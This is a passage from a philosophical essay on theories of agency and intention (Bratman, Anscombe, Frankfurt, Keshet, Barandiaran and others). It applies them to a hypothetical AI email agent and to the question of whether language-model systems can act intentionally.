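Someone who wants clean teeth and knows that this takes a dentist will still not go to one until they intend to. Davidson at first treated an intention as just a suitable desire and belief. He later identified it with an unconditional judgment that an action is desirable. The American philosopher Michael Bratman thought that this still left out a major function of intentions, which is to help people plan.

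Suppose Ruth has to find a new time for the meeting, and Monday and Tuesday are equally good, so she can't choose by judging which is more desirable. She settles on Monday and stops weighing the two. She then turns down a conflicting Monday lunch, books a room, and works out when to send the agenda. Her intention has ruled out some options and given her new problems to solve. If she reopened the question every time she looked at the calendar, booking a room would be pointless. Bratman therefore thinks that intentions have to resist reconsideration, especially in beings with limited time to think, although Ruth should reconsider if the room floods.

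Sergio Tenenbaum does not accept that this takes a special state of mind. He argues that the rational rules for following a plan are the same as those for any action already under way, such as making an omelette, so future intentions add nothing to the theory of rationality. If he is right, Ruth's plan for Monday is an early phase of holding the meeting, though it would still have to persist and shape what she does next.

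### Bratman's theory as software

Bratman's work had an unusually direct influence on AI. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, turned parts of it into a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). They represent the future as a tree with a branch for each course of events open to the agent. The agent's beliefs correspond to a set of these trees, one for each way the world might be as far as it knows. Its goals correspond to trees with only the branches it wants, and its intentions to trees with only the branches it has committed itself to attempting. The agent intends something if it is true in every one of the intention trees.

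Earlier researchers had defined intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff give them equal standing, which lets them describe agents that differ only in how stubborn they are. A "single-minded" agent, for example, obeys this rule, in simplified notation:

INTEND(φ) until [BEL(φ) or not BEL(φ is still possible)]

Here φ is what the agent intends to bring about, and BEL marks what it believes. The table applies their three kinds of commitment to an agent that gets its goals from a manager and intends to cancel a meeting by email.

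| Commitment | Keeps the intention until | If the mail server fails for good | If the manager wants the meeting after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | Gives up | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Gives up | Gives up |

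The open-minded agent gives up in the mail server case too, because in this logic an agent can only have goals it believes it can achieve.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that no intention lasts forever. A blindly committed agent will therefore eventually believe that it has succeeded, since nothing else would end its intention. They admit that this theorem is less useful than it looks. Its proof never uses the axiom that connects intending with acting, so the result would hold whether or not the agent acted on its intentions. A better theorem adds the assumptions that the agent performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs.

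Four years later, Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described an air-traffic system called OASIS that was then on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system might have to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while keeping the runway as busy as possible, and the wind can change while it is still calculating. If it recalculates the best plan after every change, it may never finish. If it carries out its first plan regardless, as a conventional program would, the plan may be useless by the time the aircraft arrive. Bratman's argument for intentions applies here because the computer has limited time. It should store the chosen plan and reconsider it only when something significant happens.

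Most of what the engineers left out was the difficult part of Bratman's theory, namely when it is reasonable to reconsider an intention. The 1991 paper leaves a detailed analysis for later, and the 1995 paper assumes that the system can recognise a significant change instantly. Ruth has to judge whether a rumour about the auditors' train is worth reopening her plans for, and that judgment takes time too. One odd consequence of the logic is that its agents intend every logical truth, for instance that it will either rain on Thursday or not. The logic also has no place for Davidson's "right way". Under one axiom, an agent that intends a basic action performs it, and a fault that happened to produce the intended output would satisfy that axiom.

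### Beliefs by the job they do

Rao and Georgeff call a component the system's "beliefs" if it stores information about the environment and the system updates it after sensing. It can be a database or a single variable. Labelling a database "beliefs" doesn't give a machine beliefs, but *functionalists*, who form a large school in the philosophy of mind, think the engineer is right to look at what the component does. They hold that a state is a belief, a desire or an intention because of its role, meaning what produces it, what it combines with and what it leads to. The causal theory fits this view well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory without mentioning neurons: a being can act if it has the right functional organisation, so that its attitudes would cause the right movements in the right way.

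The email system can be made to fit it quite closely. Suppose its notes contain the line "Cancel Thursday: write to the invitees, then release the room." The runtime puts this line into the model's input at every step. While the line is there, the system does not reconsider whether to postpone the meeting instead, and after sending the emails it looks up the room booking, which nobody mentioned in the request. The line persists, excludes a rival option and prompts further planning, as intentions do in Bratman's account. The list of invitees works like a belief. It came from the calendar, the system will correct it if the calendar changes, and it could serve a different goal, such as ordering five lunches.

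An engineer can easily check whether the notes affect what the model does, though nobody can run such a clean experiment on Ruth. If the engineer deletes one name from the stored list and the system then writes to four people instead of five, the list determined whom it wrote to.

The best-known kind of objection is that a sticky note on Ruth's monitor could also read "cancel Thursday", and a sticky note has no intentions. Functionalists reply that the intention belongs to the whole system that writes the line, reads it and acts on it, rather than to the note alone, in the way that a person with severe memory loss might rely on a diary. The objection has more force against a system that can use its notes for only one purpose, because on the account that Dung adopts, beliefs must be able to serve different goals.

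Many philosophers think belief requires more than a role that can be described from outside. On realist views, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a system has beliefs only if it has internal states with the right representational content, and it is far from obvious that AI systems do. Laboratory work on planning inside language models bears on this. Davidson himself thought that only beings with language have beliefs, which excludes animals such as cats. A realist can accept that a language model produces fluent language and still ask whether the word "Thursday" in its notes means anything to the system, or only to the people who read them.

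### Whether there is one agent there

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, attack the case from a different direction. Before asking whether a system has intentions, one has to be able to say which thing has them. They set four conditions. An observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings (identifiability). It must remain the same agent during a session (continuity) and across separate sessions (persistence), and its descriptions, aims and actions must not contradict one another (consistency). They argue that language-model agents struggle to meet any of these, because of how the underlying models work:

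- A model keeps no record of one exchange when it starts the next.
- It samples its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers.
- Small changes in wording can produce large changes in output.
- It deals with the world only through text, and the text may be incomplete or misleading.

Perrier and Bennett argue that adding a memory does not solve this, because a memory is just more text in the input. The model may ignore or contradict it, and two agents can share one model and part of one memory, so it is unclear where one ends and the other begins. Tools leave a useful record of what happened, but the model may call them differently next time. To the objection that people are inconsistent too, Perrier and Bennett reply that a person remains the same person however anyone describes them, whereas changing the prompt can change what a language-model agent is. They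 conclude that such systems have no mental states in the traditional sense, and that observers infer apparent mental states from a series of outputs.

The last point seems hasty. In the email system, the trail of outputs goes back in as input and changes what happens next, so it is more than evidence for an observer's guesses. The argument from missing memory also infers that the whole system lacks a lasting state because one part does. A computer's processor has to fetch earlier results from memory too, yet the computer has a lasting state. Some variation is also harmless. If Ruth wrote the apology twice, she would word it differently each time. It would be a problem if she wrote to different people each time, or cancelled the meeting on one attempt and confirmed it on the other.

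The argument's description of the design remains correct in 2026 as long as a runtime stores an agent's memory as text and feeds it back to a model with fixed weights. Perrier and Bennett's claim that such agents cannot keep to a goal is about performance, and they based it on research into earlier models. Agents in 2026 work towards one goal for much longer than those did, which would be impossible if they lost it every few steps. This is good evidence of continuity within a task but little evidence of persistence between tasks, because an agent could finish a long job faithfully and show quite different priorities when someone starts it again the next day.

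Perrier and Bennett treat the size of the problem as largely an empirical question and want developers to measure it before, during and after deployment. A tester could stop the email system after it has sent two of the five emails, restart it from the saved notes, and see whether it writes to the other three people without apologising to the first two again. She could also reword the request twenty ways and count how often the recipients change. A system that passed both tests would have the stability that intentions need on Bratman's account, at least for this kind of task.

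### Where the agent went

A more radical objection applies to Ruth as much as to any machine. On the causal theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, the intention causes finger movements, and an email goes out. Critics, including the British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, object that this describes only a series of events, each causing the next, in which nobody does anything.

O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, applies the worry to AI by imagining a computer that has belief-like and desire-like states. In a certain informational state, the computer has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it, and a 20 per cent chance of that desire driving its behaviour. The designer therefore doesn't directly determine what the computer does. But it is not clear that the computer controls anything either, because these processes may take place in it without it being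 their source.

David Velleman's version of the complaint is narrower and rests on the fact that people can disown their own motives. Suppose an old grudge leads Ruth to write coldly to one of the five invitees, and she is dismayed when she rereads the email. The grudge caused the wording, but she disowns that motive. Velleman concluded that the standard theory captures at best a defective kind of action. To fix the theory, he looked for a motive that an agent cannot disown. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which would play the agent's part. Mele answered that a desire cannot be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also thought that Velleman had confused taking part badly with not taking part. This seems right about the cold email, because Ruth would owe her colleague an apology, which would make no sense if she had taken no part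 in writing it.

Helen Steward starts from the agent instead. On her view, an agent is something that things can be "up to", and acting means settling something that was not already settled. Maud van Lier, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, sets out this account and applies it to AI in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. Much of the animal kingdom has agency in this sense. An animal has to eat, but it is up to the animal when to eat, which way to go and how fast to chew. Steward holds that an exercise of agency never has to happen, so nothing would ever act if the past fixed everything in advance. She takes the many animals that seem to settle things as evidence that the past does not fix everything. Van Lier finds this persuasive but not proven, and uses a weaker test, on which it makes sense to call a system an agent if things appear to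 be up to it.

Van Lier explains the kind of autonomy involved with an idea from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Someone who knows Ruth's style can roughly predict how she will handle an awkward email, but she can always depart from it. Her style comes from the kind of being she is, her personal history and her surroundings. A language model is also predictable up to a point, since it calculates probabilities for the next word and picks partly by chance. Van Lier leaves open whether that is enough, whether training on a body of text amounts to a personal history, and whether the model can choose not to respond or start anything without a prompt. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, surveyed the capacities that philosophers link to agency, including setting goals and settling things, and found almost no one prepared to attribute any of them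 to AI systems.

Some of these questions are easier to answer for the email system than for a chatbot, because a programmer can let the email system start work on a schedule and give it the option of sending nothing. But chance is unlikely to be what makes an outcome up to a system. Programmers can set a language model to always pick the most likely word. If agency came from random sampling, changing that setting would remove the system's agency even if it kept cancelling the same meetings for the same stored reasons. O'Brien's computer also supports this, since its 80 per cent chance makes it independent of its designer without giving it control.

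Causalists reply that their account does include the agent, because the beliefs and desires in it are Ruth's own. O'Brien reports that they suspect talk of "belief-like" states is misleading because it describes a psychology too thin to belong to anyone. On this view, for the email to be up to Ruth is for it to depend on what she believes, wants and intends, with those attitudes guiding her as she writes. Causalists add that calling Ruth herself the cause, in addition to these attitudes, does not explain how she exercises control.

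According to causalists, the email sent after the crash was not up to the system. An email it rewrote after finding a sixth invitee could be, provided its stored goals and information really are desires and beliefs. Steward would also ask whether the system could have left the meeting alone with everything else exactly the same. We can't answer that question about Ruth by experiment, because we can't rerun the past.

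## Practical knowledge and commitment

Causalists explain Ruth's email by the beliefs, desires and intentions that produced it. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe denied that an intention is something separate that must be added to behaviour. She thought that an intentional action has its own order, which the agent can spell out when asked "Why?"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* traces her book *Intention* (1957) to her opposition to Oxford University's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. She considered him a murderer for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some defended Truman by saying that he had only signed a piece of paper. To answer them, she needed to explain how signing a piece of paper can also be killing people.

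### Asking "Why?"

In Anscombe's main example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He is pumping to refill a house's water supply with poisoned water, because he wants to kill the people inside. All of these describe one action, and it is intentional under each description because he can give each as his reason for the one before.

He is also casting a funny shadow on the rock behind him. If somebody asks why, he will say he hadn't noticed, which shows that the action is not intentional under that description. Answering that he only found out by watching himself would show the same thing, but answering "No reason" would not, because people can do things on purpose for no reason, such as doodling.

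Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares these descriptions to nested Russian dolls. The man hopes that the deaths will bring about a better world, but he has no idea how they would, so bringing about a better world is not part of what he is doing. He also can't choose which description counts. If he is accused of murder, saying that he meant only to earn his wages is no defence. An explanation of why someone is acting also has to make sense given what that person believes. A man who says he is going upstairs to fetch a camera, when he knows it is in the basement, has not explained why he is going upstairs.

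Ruth is typing because she is writing an apology, and she is writing it to cancel the meeting. When asked why it acted, the email system can similarly output that it opened the calendar to get the list of invitees, and that it needed the list to tell them the meeting was off. But a language model could give equally sensible answers about a log of Ruth's actions, or about a script that always opens the calendar first. Anscombe's question "Why?" applies only if the answer expresses something the agent already knew while acting.

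### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe called this *practical knowledge*. Ruth knows that she is writing to five people without watching her hands, but a colleague would have to look at her screen to know. Anscombe compared practical knowledge to the knowledge of someone who directs a building project by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. If all goes well, the director knows what the builders are doing because they are doing what the director ordered.

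It is hard to see how anyone could know about events outside their own mind without observing them. *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’* (2010) discusses someone who knows without observation that he is painting a wall yellow, although one would expect him to have to check the wall's colour.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if both lists say butter and the man has bought margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing his list, whereas the detective's mistake is in what he wrote.

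Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and many use the phrase to contrast desires with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Anscombe instead meant that there are two ways of knowing the same fact. The detective knows there is butter in the basket because he recorded it correctly, and the shopper knows it because he carried out his plan correctly.

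The email system's notes can contain both kinds of list. Suppose the system writes down the names of five people to email, and the runtime logs each email it sends. At the end, Priya is in the plan but missing from the log. If the runtime sent her email but failed to record it, the log needs correcting. If the system skipped her, it should write to her now. Deleting her name from the plan would make the lists match without correcting the mistake, just as a shopper who bought margarine instead of butter wouldn't correct the mistake by changing the shopping list.

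An engineer could easily test which of these the system does. Passing would show that it treats the plan as something to carry out, even though the manager supplied the goal, because Anscombe's shopper stands in the same relation to his list whether he wrote it or his wife gave it to him. But correcting the performance is not enough for practical knowledge, since a few lines of ordinary code can retry until every name has a tick, and a thermostat also corrects the room rather than the set point.

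### Knowing without looking

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, adopt a three-part summary of Anscombe's view. People act intentionally only if they know what they are doing, know it without observing themselves, and can explain why they are doing it without observing themselves.

The email system appears to fail the second condition. It learns what it has done from text the runtime feeds back to it, much as the detective's client would. If an engineer inserted a false line saying that it had already written to Priya, it would probably report that it had. Tampering with Ruth's sent folder could fool her next week, but not while she is typing. However, the system's notes also direct what it does next, whereas the detective's notes have no effect on the shopper. Experiments on whether models recognise their own outputs are also relevant.

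However, philosophers dispute whether people meet the conditions. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies but doubts that he is succeeding. Davidson said that if the man is making ten, he is doing so intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that if the man can check and press again, he may well know that he is making ten copies, even before he has finished. If he has only one attempt, they argue, making ten legible copies would depend too much on luck to be intentional.

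A later case from the philosopher John Schwenkler is harder to answer. A man is filling one of several cisterns. He knows that some of them are broken but not which, and his happens to be sound. He is filling it on purpose and with full control, but he can say only that he thinks he is filling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several weaker conditions that philosophers have proposed in response. Davidson's version requires agents to know what they are doing under at least one description that makes it intentional. Ruth could meet this condition by knowing that she is writing an email, even if she doesn't know whether all five will arrive.

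Some philosophers also think practical knowledge rests on inference. On Sarah Paul's view, Ruth knows what she intends and infers, too quickly to notice, that she is doing it. Peter Carruthers goes further and holds that we know our own actions by the same processes we use to interpret other people, though with much more evidence. If Carruthers is right, Ruth is more like a system reading its own notes than she would suppose. Critics reply that such knowledge would leave her a spectator of her own actions. Anyone who wants to use practical knowledge to distinguish Ruth from the email system must first show that her knowledge of her actions doesn't rest on inference.

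Zhang and Varshney argue that people learn to give reasons among other conscious beings who can question them, and that an AI tool, which isn't conscious, can only simulate this. Their main concern is the user. If a man has an AI tool shade part of his drawing and can say only that the tool rendered it that way, he knows less about what he is doing than if he had shaded it himself. The same would be true of a manager who couldn't say why Priya received an email.

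This argument is persuasive about users. Applied to the tool, it assumes that the tool lacks consciousness, and it may treat exchanging reasons as more important than Anscombe did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads her as holding that animals can act intentionally, though not in the language-dependent way that people can. For example, a cat stalks a bird in order to catch it, even though the cat can't explain why.

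### Taking a stand on one's own motives

People can also ask whether to act on a motive at all. Suppose that as Ruth starts writing, she notices that she is annoyed with one of the invitees and would enjoy being curt with him. She decides that her annoyance should not affect what she writes, and she sends him the same apology as everyone else.

Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance applies to spiders as well as people, but he had a separate account of what is special about people. In 1971 he argued that a *person* also has desires about which desires to act on. Ruth wants to be curt, but she wants that desire not to move her. An addict who hates his craving also wants it not to move him, but it does. Frankfurt called a being with no such higher-order desires a "wanton". A wanton may reason skilfully about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires prevails. The Stanford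 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* confirm that Frankfurt didn't use his argument about guidance to support this account of human agency.

A programmer could give the email system a higher-order rule, such as "do not let the wish to finish quickly decide whom you write to". The rule might work well, but it would be one more instruction in the notes, and it is unclear why it would be more the system's own than the goal it restrains. Gary Watson raised the same problem about people. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so Frankfurt has to explain why the higher one is Ruth's own in a way that the annoyance is not.

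David Velleman's answer appeals to a desire to understand oneself. Suppose Ruth thinks, "I will write to all five, because I have just decided to." If she wants to know what she is doing, she has a motive to make that thought true. On this view, an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do that helps to make itself true.

One objection is that she could satisfy the same desire by dropping the belief, as the detective does when he corrects his list. Another is that some predictions that come true in this way are not intentions. For example, someone may trip partly because he was thinking that he would, without intending to trip.

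This second objection matters for language models. A model that has written "I will now email the five invitees" is presumably more likely to email them, because people in its training text mostly do what they have just announced. But a model that has written "I keep getting dates wrong" may also be more likely to get the next date wrong. If so, the model behaves consistently with its self-description whether or not there is any reason to behave that way, which makes it more like the man who trips than like Ruth.

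Christine Korsgaard thought the important question is who the author of an act is. When Ruth feels the urge to be curt, she can step back and ask whether it gives her a good reason. By acting on a principle she accepts, she makes the act her own rather than the work of an impulse. Korsgaard called this *self-constitution* because she thought people make themselves into unified agents by choosing this way. She held that other animals also act, but that their instincts supply their principles, so they never have to choose them.

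Frankfurt's guidance therefore describes all action, whereas the stand Ruth takes on her annoyance belongs to a distinctively human kind. Velleman similarly reserved his account for full-blooded action and accepted that people do much that falls short of it. Theories of this type often distinguish full-fledged action from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* calls "mere activity". They are a poor basis for claiming that the email system does nothing at all, since by that standard a cat does nothing either.

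David Enoch invented the "schmagent", a being that behaves just like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. He used it to argue against philosophers who try to derive ethics from that aim. An AI system might be a real schmagent if it cancelled meetings as well as Ruth does but had no concern to understand itself or to be the author of its acts.

### Keshet's argument about sampling

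Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, brings several of these ideas to bear on language models and the way they pick each next token (a word or part of a word) partly by chance. Keshet argues that this process can't support moral responsibility:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
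3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. Therefore, they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's behaviour expresses a commitment, and only the deceiver is normally to blame. Negligence is a harder case. If Ruth forgets to write to Priya, she may be at fault even though she never committed herself to leaving Priya out. Keshet could answer that Ruth is at fault because she had committed herself to telling everyone.

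In the second premise, *intentionality* means being about something. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only *derived* intentionality, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned, but a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought means something to that person. Keshet argues that a commitment must also mean something to whoever makes it, since someone who makes a promise has to understand what would count as keeping it.

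Keshet thinks free will consists in acting for reasons and owning what one does, so the third premise does not require human choices to be random or undetermined. Drawing a token at random does not make a model any freer, because unpredictability does not make anyone the author of an act.

Keshet is right about that, but the rest of the process may still respond to reasons. Suppose the email system has a 0.96 probability of sending the apologies and a 0.04 probability of asking the manager to confirm. The manager then mentions that the auditors have already booked their train, and the probabilities change to 0.08 and 0.92. The random draw works the same way in both cases, but the distribution changed because of a fact that counts against cancelling.

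If the randomness were switched off, a setting Keshet lists as "greedy decoding", the system would send the apologies in the first case and ask in the second. People sometimes leave the last step to chance too. If Ruth tossed a coin to choose between Monday and Tuesday for the new meeting, the toss would determine the day, but she would have had good reasons for ruling out Sunday.

So the fourth premise has to rest on something other than sampling. Keshet argues partly that models learn only to predict the next token of human text, and that sampling plays no part in training. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains a model on outputs it has sampled itself. A system rewarded for telling the right five people about the meeting is learning about more than the statistics of language. That doesn't show it means anything by "Thursday", but it removes one of Keshet's reasons for thinking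 it couldn't.

Keshet also relies on two older arguments. John Searle held that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get meaning if they are defined only by other symbols, as in a dictionary of a language one doesn't speak. The email system is less isolated, because its word "Priya" is connected to a calendar entry and an inbox, and a wrong address produces an error message. Keshet replies to a similar point about models that process images by citing evidence that they often neglect the image and rely on text. This is good evidence that their connection to the world is weak, but it doesn't show that they have no connection.

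Philosophers also disagree about whether anything has intrinsic intentionality. Dennett argued that human thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, much as an artefact's states get theirs from a designer, so human intentionality is derived too. Dretske thought that learning can give an internal state its meaning without any interpreter, as with the bird and the red pellets. Keshet takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality consists of and allows that it may be physical. But then he needs to say which physical facts give a state meaning for the system itself, and why they could not be true of a language model.

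The second half of the fourth premise, about owning one's actions, is more promising. Keshet points out that a model may argue in one conversation that promises ought to be kept and justify breaking them in another, with no need to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but others can hold a person to what she said last week. A system that recorded its commitments, and either kept them or explained why it hadn't, would partly meet this objection. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it concerns responsibility, which agency doesn't require, since a cat can act without being to blame for anything.

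### How much responsiveness to reasons is enough

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, also thinks that free agency depends on responding to reasons, but sets a much weaker requirement, *weak reasons-responsiveness*, which she takes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets it if, in at least one possible situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. Ruth meets it if she would have held off after learning about the auditors' train, even if she would have ignored many other good reasons.

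This is one of five conditions in her account of full digital agency, along with self-preservation, starting actions unprompted, psychological continuity and a stable personality. In her view, current language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons. Her example is a friend who asks for an opinion on a mediocre novel. No fixed rule tells a reviewer how to be both honest and helpful, so a model that handles such requests well must keep track of what the user wants and why. She asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not also respond to its own.

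Sekatskaya also answers Keshet's description of training. Training rewards next-token prediction, but we can't infer from this what mechanism the model has developed to do it. If the best way to predict text is to build a working model of the world, a trained network may contain one. Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists like Sekatskaya look at the causal roles of internal states, so this reply doesn't fully answer her argument.

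Her step from other people's reasons to a system's own is less well supported, because it is possible to follow someone's reasons without sharing them. A court interpreter, for example, follows every argument a witness makes and adjusts each sentence to it without having any stake in the case.

The low bar also creates a difficulty, because a thermostat behaves differently when there is a sufficient reason not to heat the room. It fails the test only if "recognise" means more than "react". Sekatskaya says it does, describing reasons-responsiveness as thinking and planning explicitly in terms of reasons. But Keshet denies that language models recognise reasons as reasons, so the two disagree more about what recognising a reason involves than about how many reasons an agent must respond to.

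Fischer and Ravizza held that moral responsibility requires more than weak responsiveness. The agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern and have taken ownership of the mechanism that produces its behaviour. An engineer can look for the pattern. If the email system checks with the manager when the auditors have booked a train, it should also check when they have booked flights they can't refund, but not because the manager mentions having had soup for lunch. A system that paused only at the word "train" would satisfy the weak condition but would not grasp why a booked journey counts against cancelling the meeting.

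## The biological account: self-maintenance

Sekatskaya and Keshet disagree about what it takes to recognise a reason. A bacterium presumably recognises no reasons, yet some philosophers and cognitive scientists consider it a clear example of an agent and deny that a language model is one. They think agency begins with staying alive, or with something organised in a similar way.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), complain that most definitions of an agent, including Russell and Norvig's, rely on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. The definitions do share an idea, which is that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. From this they derive three conditions:

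- **Individuality.** The system produces and maintains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its exchanges with the environment, at least some of the time.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates those exchanges by norms that come from what keeps it going.

### What the conditions require

A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots usually count as individuals in much the same way, because their parts hold together and do a job that people care about. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on. An organism avoids this regress by drawing its own boundary. Abel and colleagues, by contrast, think someone always has to choose the boundary.

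It is harder to say what makes a system the source of an exchange. It can't be that the system supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics don't help much either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move almost identically after the first instant. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look for a system that changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In simplified notation:

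dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of the environment. In the first two lines, each affects how the other changes, which is as true of a falling rock as of a diver. In the third line, which only has to hold occasionally, the system changes p, one of the conditions that govern the first two. While the diver stands on the cliff, the ground holds her up. When she pushes off, she changes that condition and falls.

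Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as one more variable. A thermostat also seems to meet this condition for agency, because closing its switch changes how the room's temperature behaves. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, points out that slightly longer days can set billions of birds migrating, whereas pushing them the same distance would take vastly more energy. But a thermostat's switch also releases far more energy than it takes to close, so the other two conditions have to provide most of the distinction between organisms and machines.

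Normativity means that the system can fail by a standard of its own. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. One of Barandiaran and colleagues' five test cases is the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease, which come from that person's own body but don't serve any norm.

| Case | An individual? | Source of the exchange? | Norms of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
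| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No, ordinary physics drives it | Yes, if the result helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The bacterium and the sugar

A bacterium uses sugar to make its own parts, including a membrane that holds its chemical reactions together. The reactions rebuild the membrane, and without it they would soon stop. The bacterium therefore meets the first condition, since its own activity, rather than a biologist's choice, creates its boundary.

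A bacterium's norms follow from its self-maintenance and don't depend on an observer. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps the reactions going, and some other chemicals are bad for it because they damage the membrane.

The bacterium swims by rotating filaments called flagella, and it steers by changing how often they reverse direction. It can detect only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling. It adjusts its flagella in response, so it tends to end up where there is more sugar. Because it changes its own exchanges with the water instead of drifting, it also meets the condition of being the source of those exchanges.

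Barandiaran and colleagues use the example of a bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism. A bacterium that swam towards anything chemically similar to sugar, including a sweetener it couldn't digest, would instead be following a fixed rule that usually happens to help it. Barandiaran and colleagues want the whole system to do the regulating, but they leave two questions open: what to say about reflexes, which help an organism but can run independently of the rest of it, and how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, likewise finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactive theory defines value and norms. These questions matter for machines because, if a fixed rule supplied by evolution is enough to make a bacterium an agent, it is harder to explain why a fixed rule supplied by an engineer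 could never do the same for a machine.

Defenders of the biological account can call a bacterium an agent without claiming that it thinks. The philosopher Fermín Fulda places single-celled organisms between machines and thinkers, because they adapt too well to be mere machines but cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers do.

This account and Butlin's learning account differ on several cases. A spider that builds its web purely by instinct is acting according to this account, but not according to Butlin's. A duplicate of Ruth that appeared five minutes ago would also qualify as an agent immediately, because the three conditions concern how a system is organised now, not how it came to be that way.

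### Goals that have nothing to do with survival

Ruth's apology doesn't feed or repair the cells in her body. To cover cases like hers, Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent without mentioning chemistry. In their definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Each process would run down if left on its own. The network also depends on conditions in its environment, and it adjusts its exchanges with that environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes.

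The processes can be habits. Ruth checks her calendar every morning, so she answers invitations promptly. Colleagues therefore rely on her to arrange things, which gives her a reason to keep checking her calendar. Each habit supports another, and each would fade without use. Leaving five people to turn up for a cancelled meeting would put the pattern at risk. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of a philosopher working on an article. He struggles over a sentence because he wants the analysis to be good, and he wants that because being a philosopher is part of who he is.

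People also act against their habits. A woman who gives up smoking is resisting a habit that sustains itself very well. A defender of the account can answer that other habits, such as looking after her children, were stronger. But if any act can be explained by some habit, the claim that actions maintain the agent rules nothing out. To avoid this, the defender would have to identify her network of habits first and then predict what she will do to protect it.

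Software can also have self-sustaining patterns. For example, a video recommender that suggests quiz shows can make its users fonder of them, which leads it to suggest more. It falls short of the definition because it has one loop rather than a network and would do nothing to protect the pattern. If its users drifted towards documentaries, it would recommend those instead. Still, the example suggests that a program might satisfy the definition without having a body.

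### Burge's more permissive notion

The American philosopher Tyler Burge has a less demanding account of agency, which doesn't require an organism's norms to come from self-maintenance. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, quotes his description of primitive agency as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism". Burge's example is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that turns its body so that its mouth opening faces its food. The whole organism eats, whereas the widening of its gullet is the behavior of a part. The paramecium doesn't need beliefs or intentions to have primitive agency.

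Burge does not count all behaviour of the whole organism as action. He excludes shivering, sneezing and a deer freezing in headlights, because they do not come from the animal's "central behavioral capacities". Pollon objects that Burge never explains what these capacities are. In large animals they correspond roughly to what the central nervous system controls, but a paramecium has no nervous system. Pollon argues that on the most natural biological readings, every behaviour counts as an action, including sneezing. If Burge narrows the idea to fit his examples, it requires the mental representations he wanted to do without. Burge could reply that the examples come first and biology will eventually explain what unites them. Pollon answers that, if so, no discovery could count against the theory.

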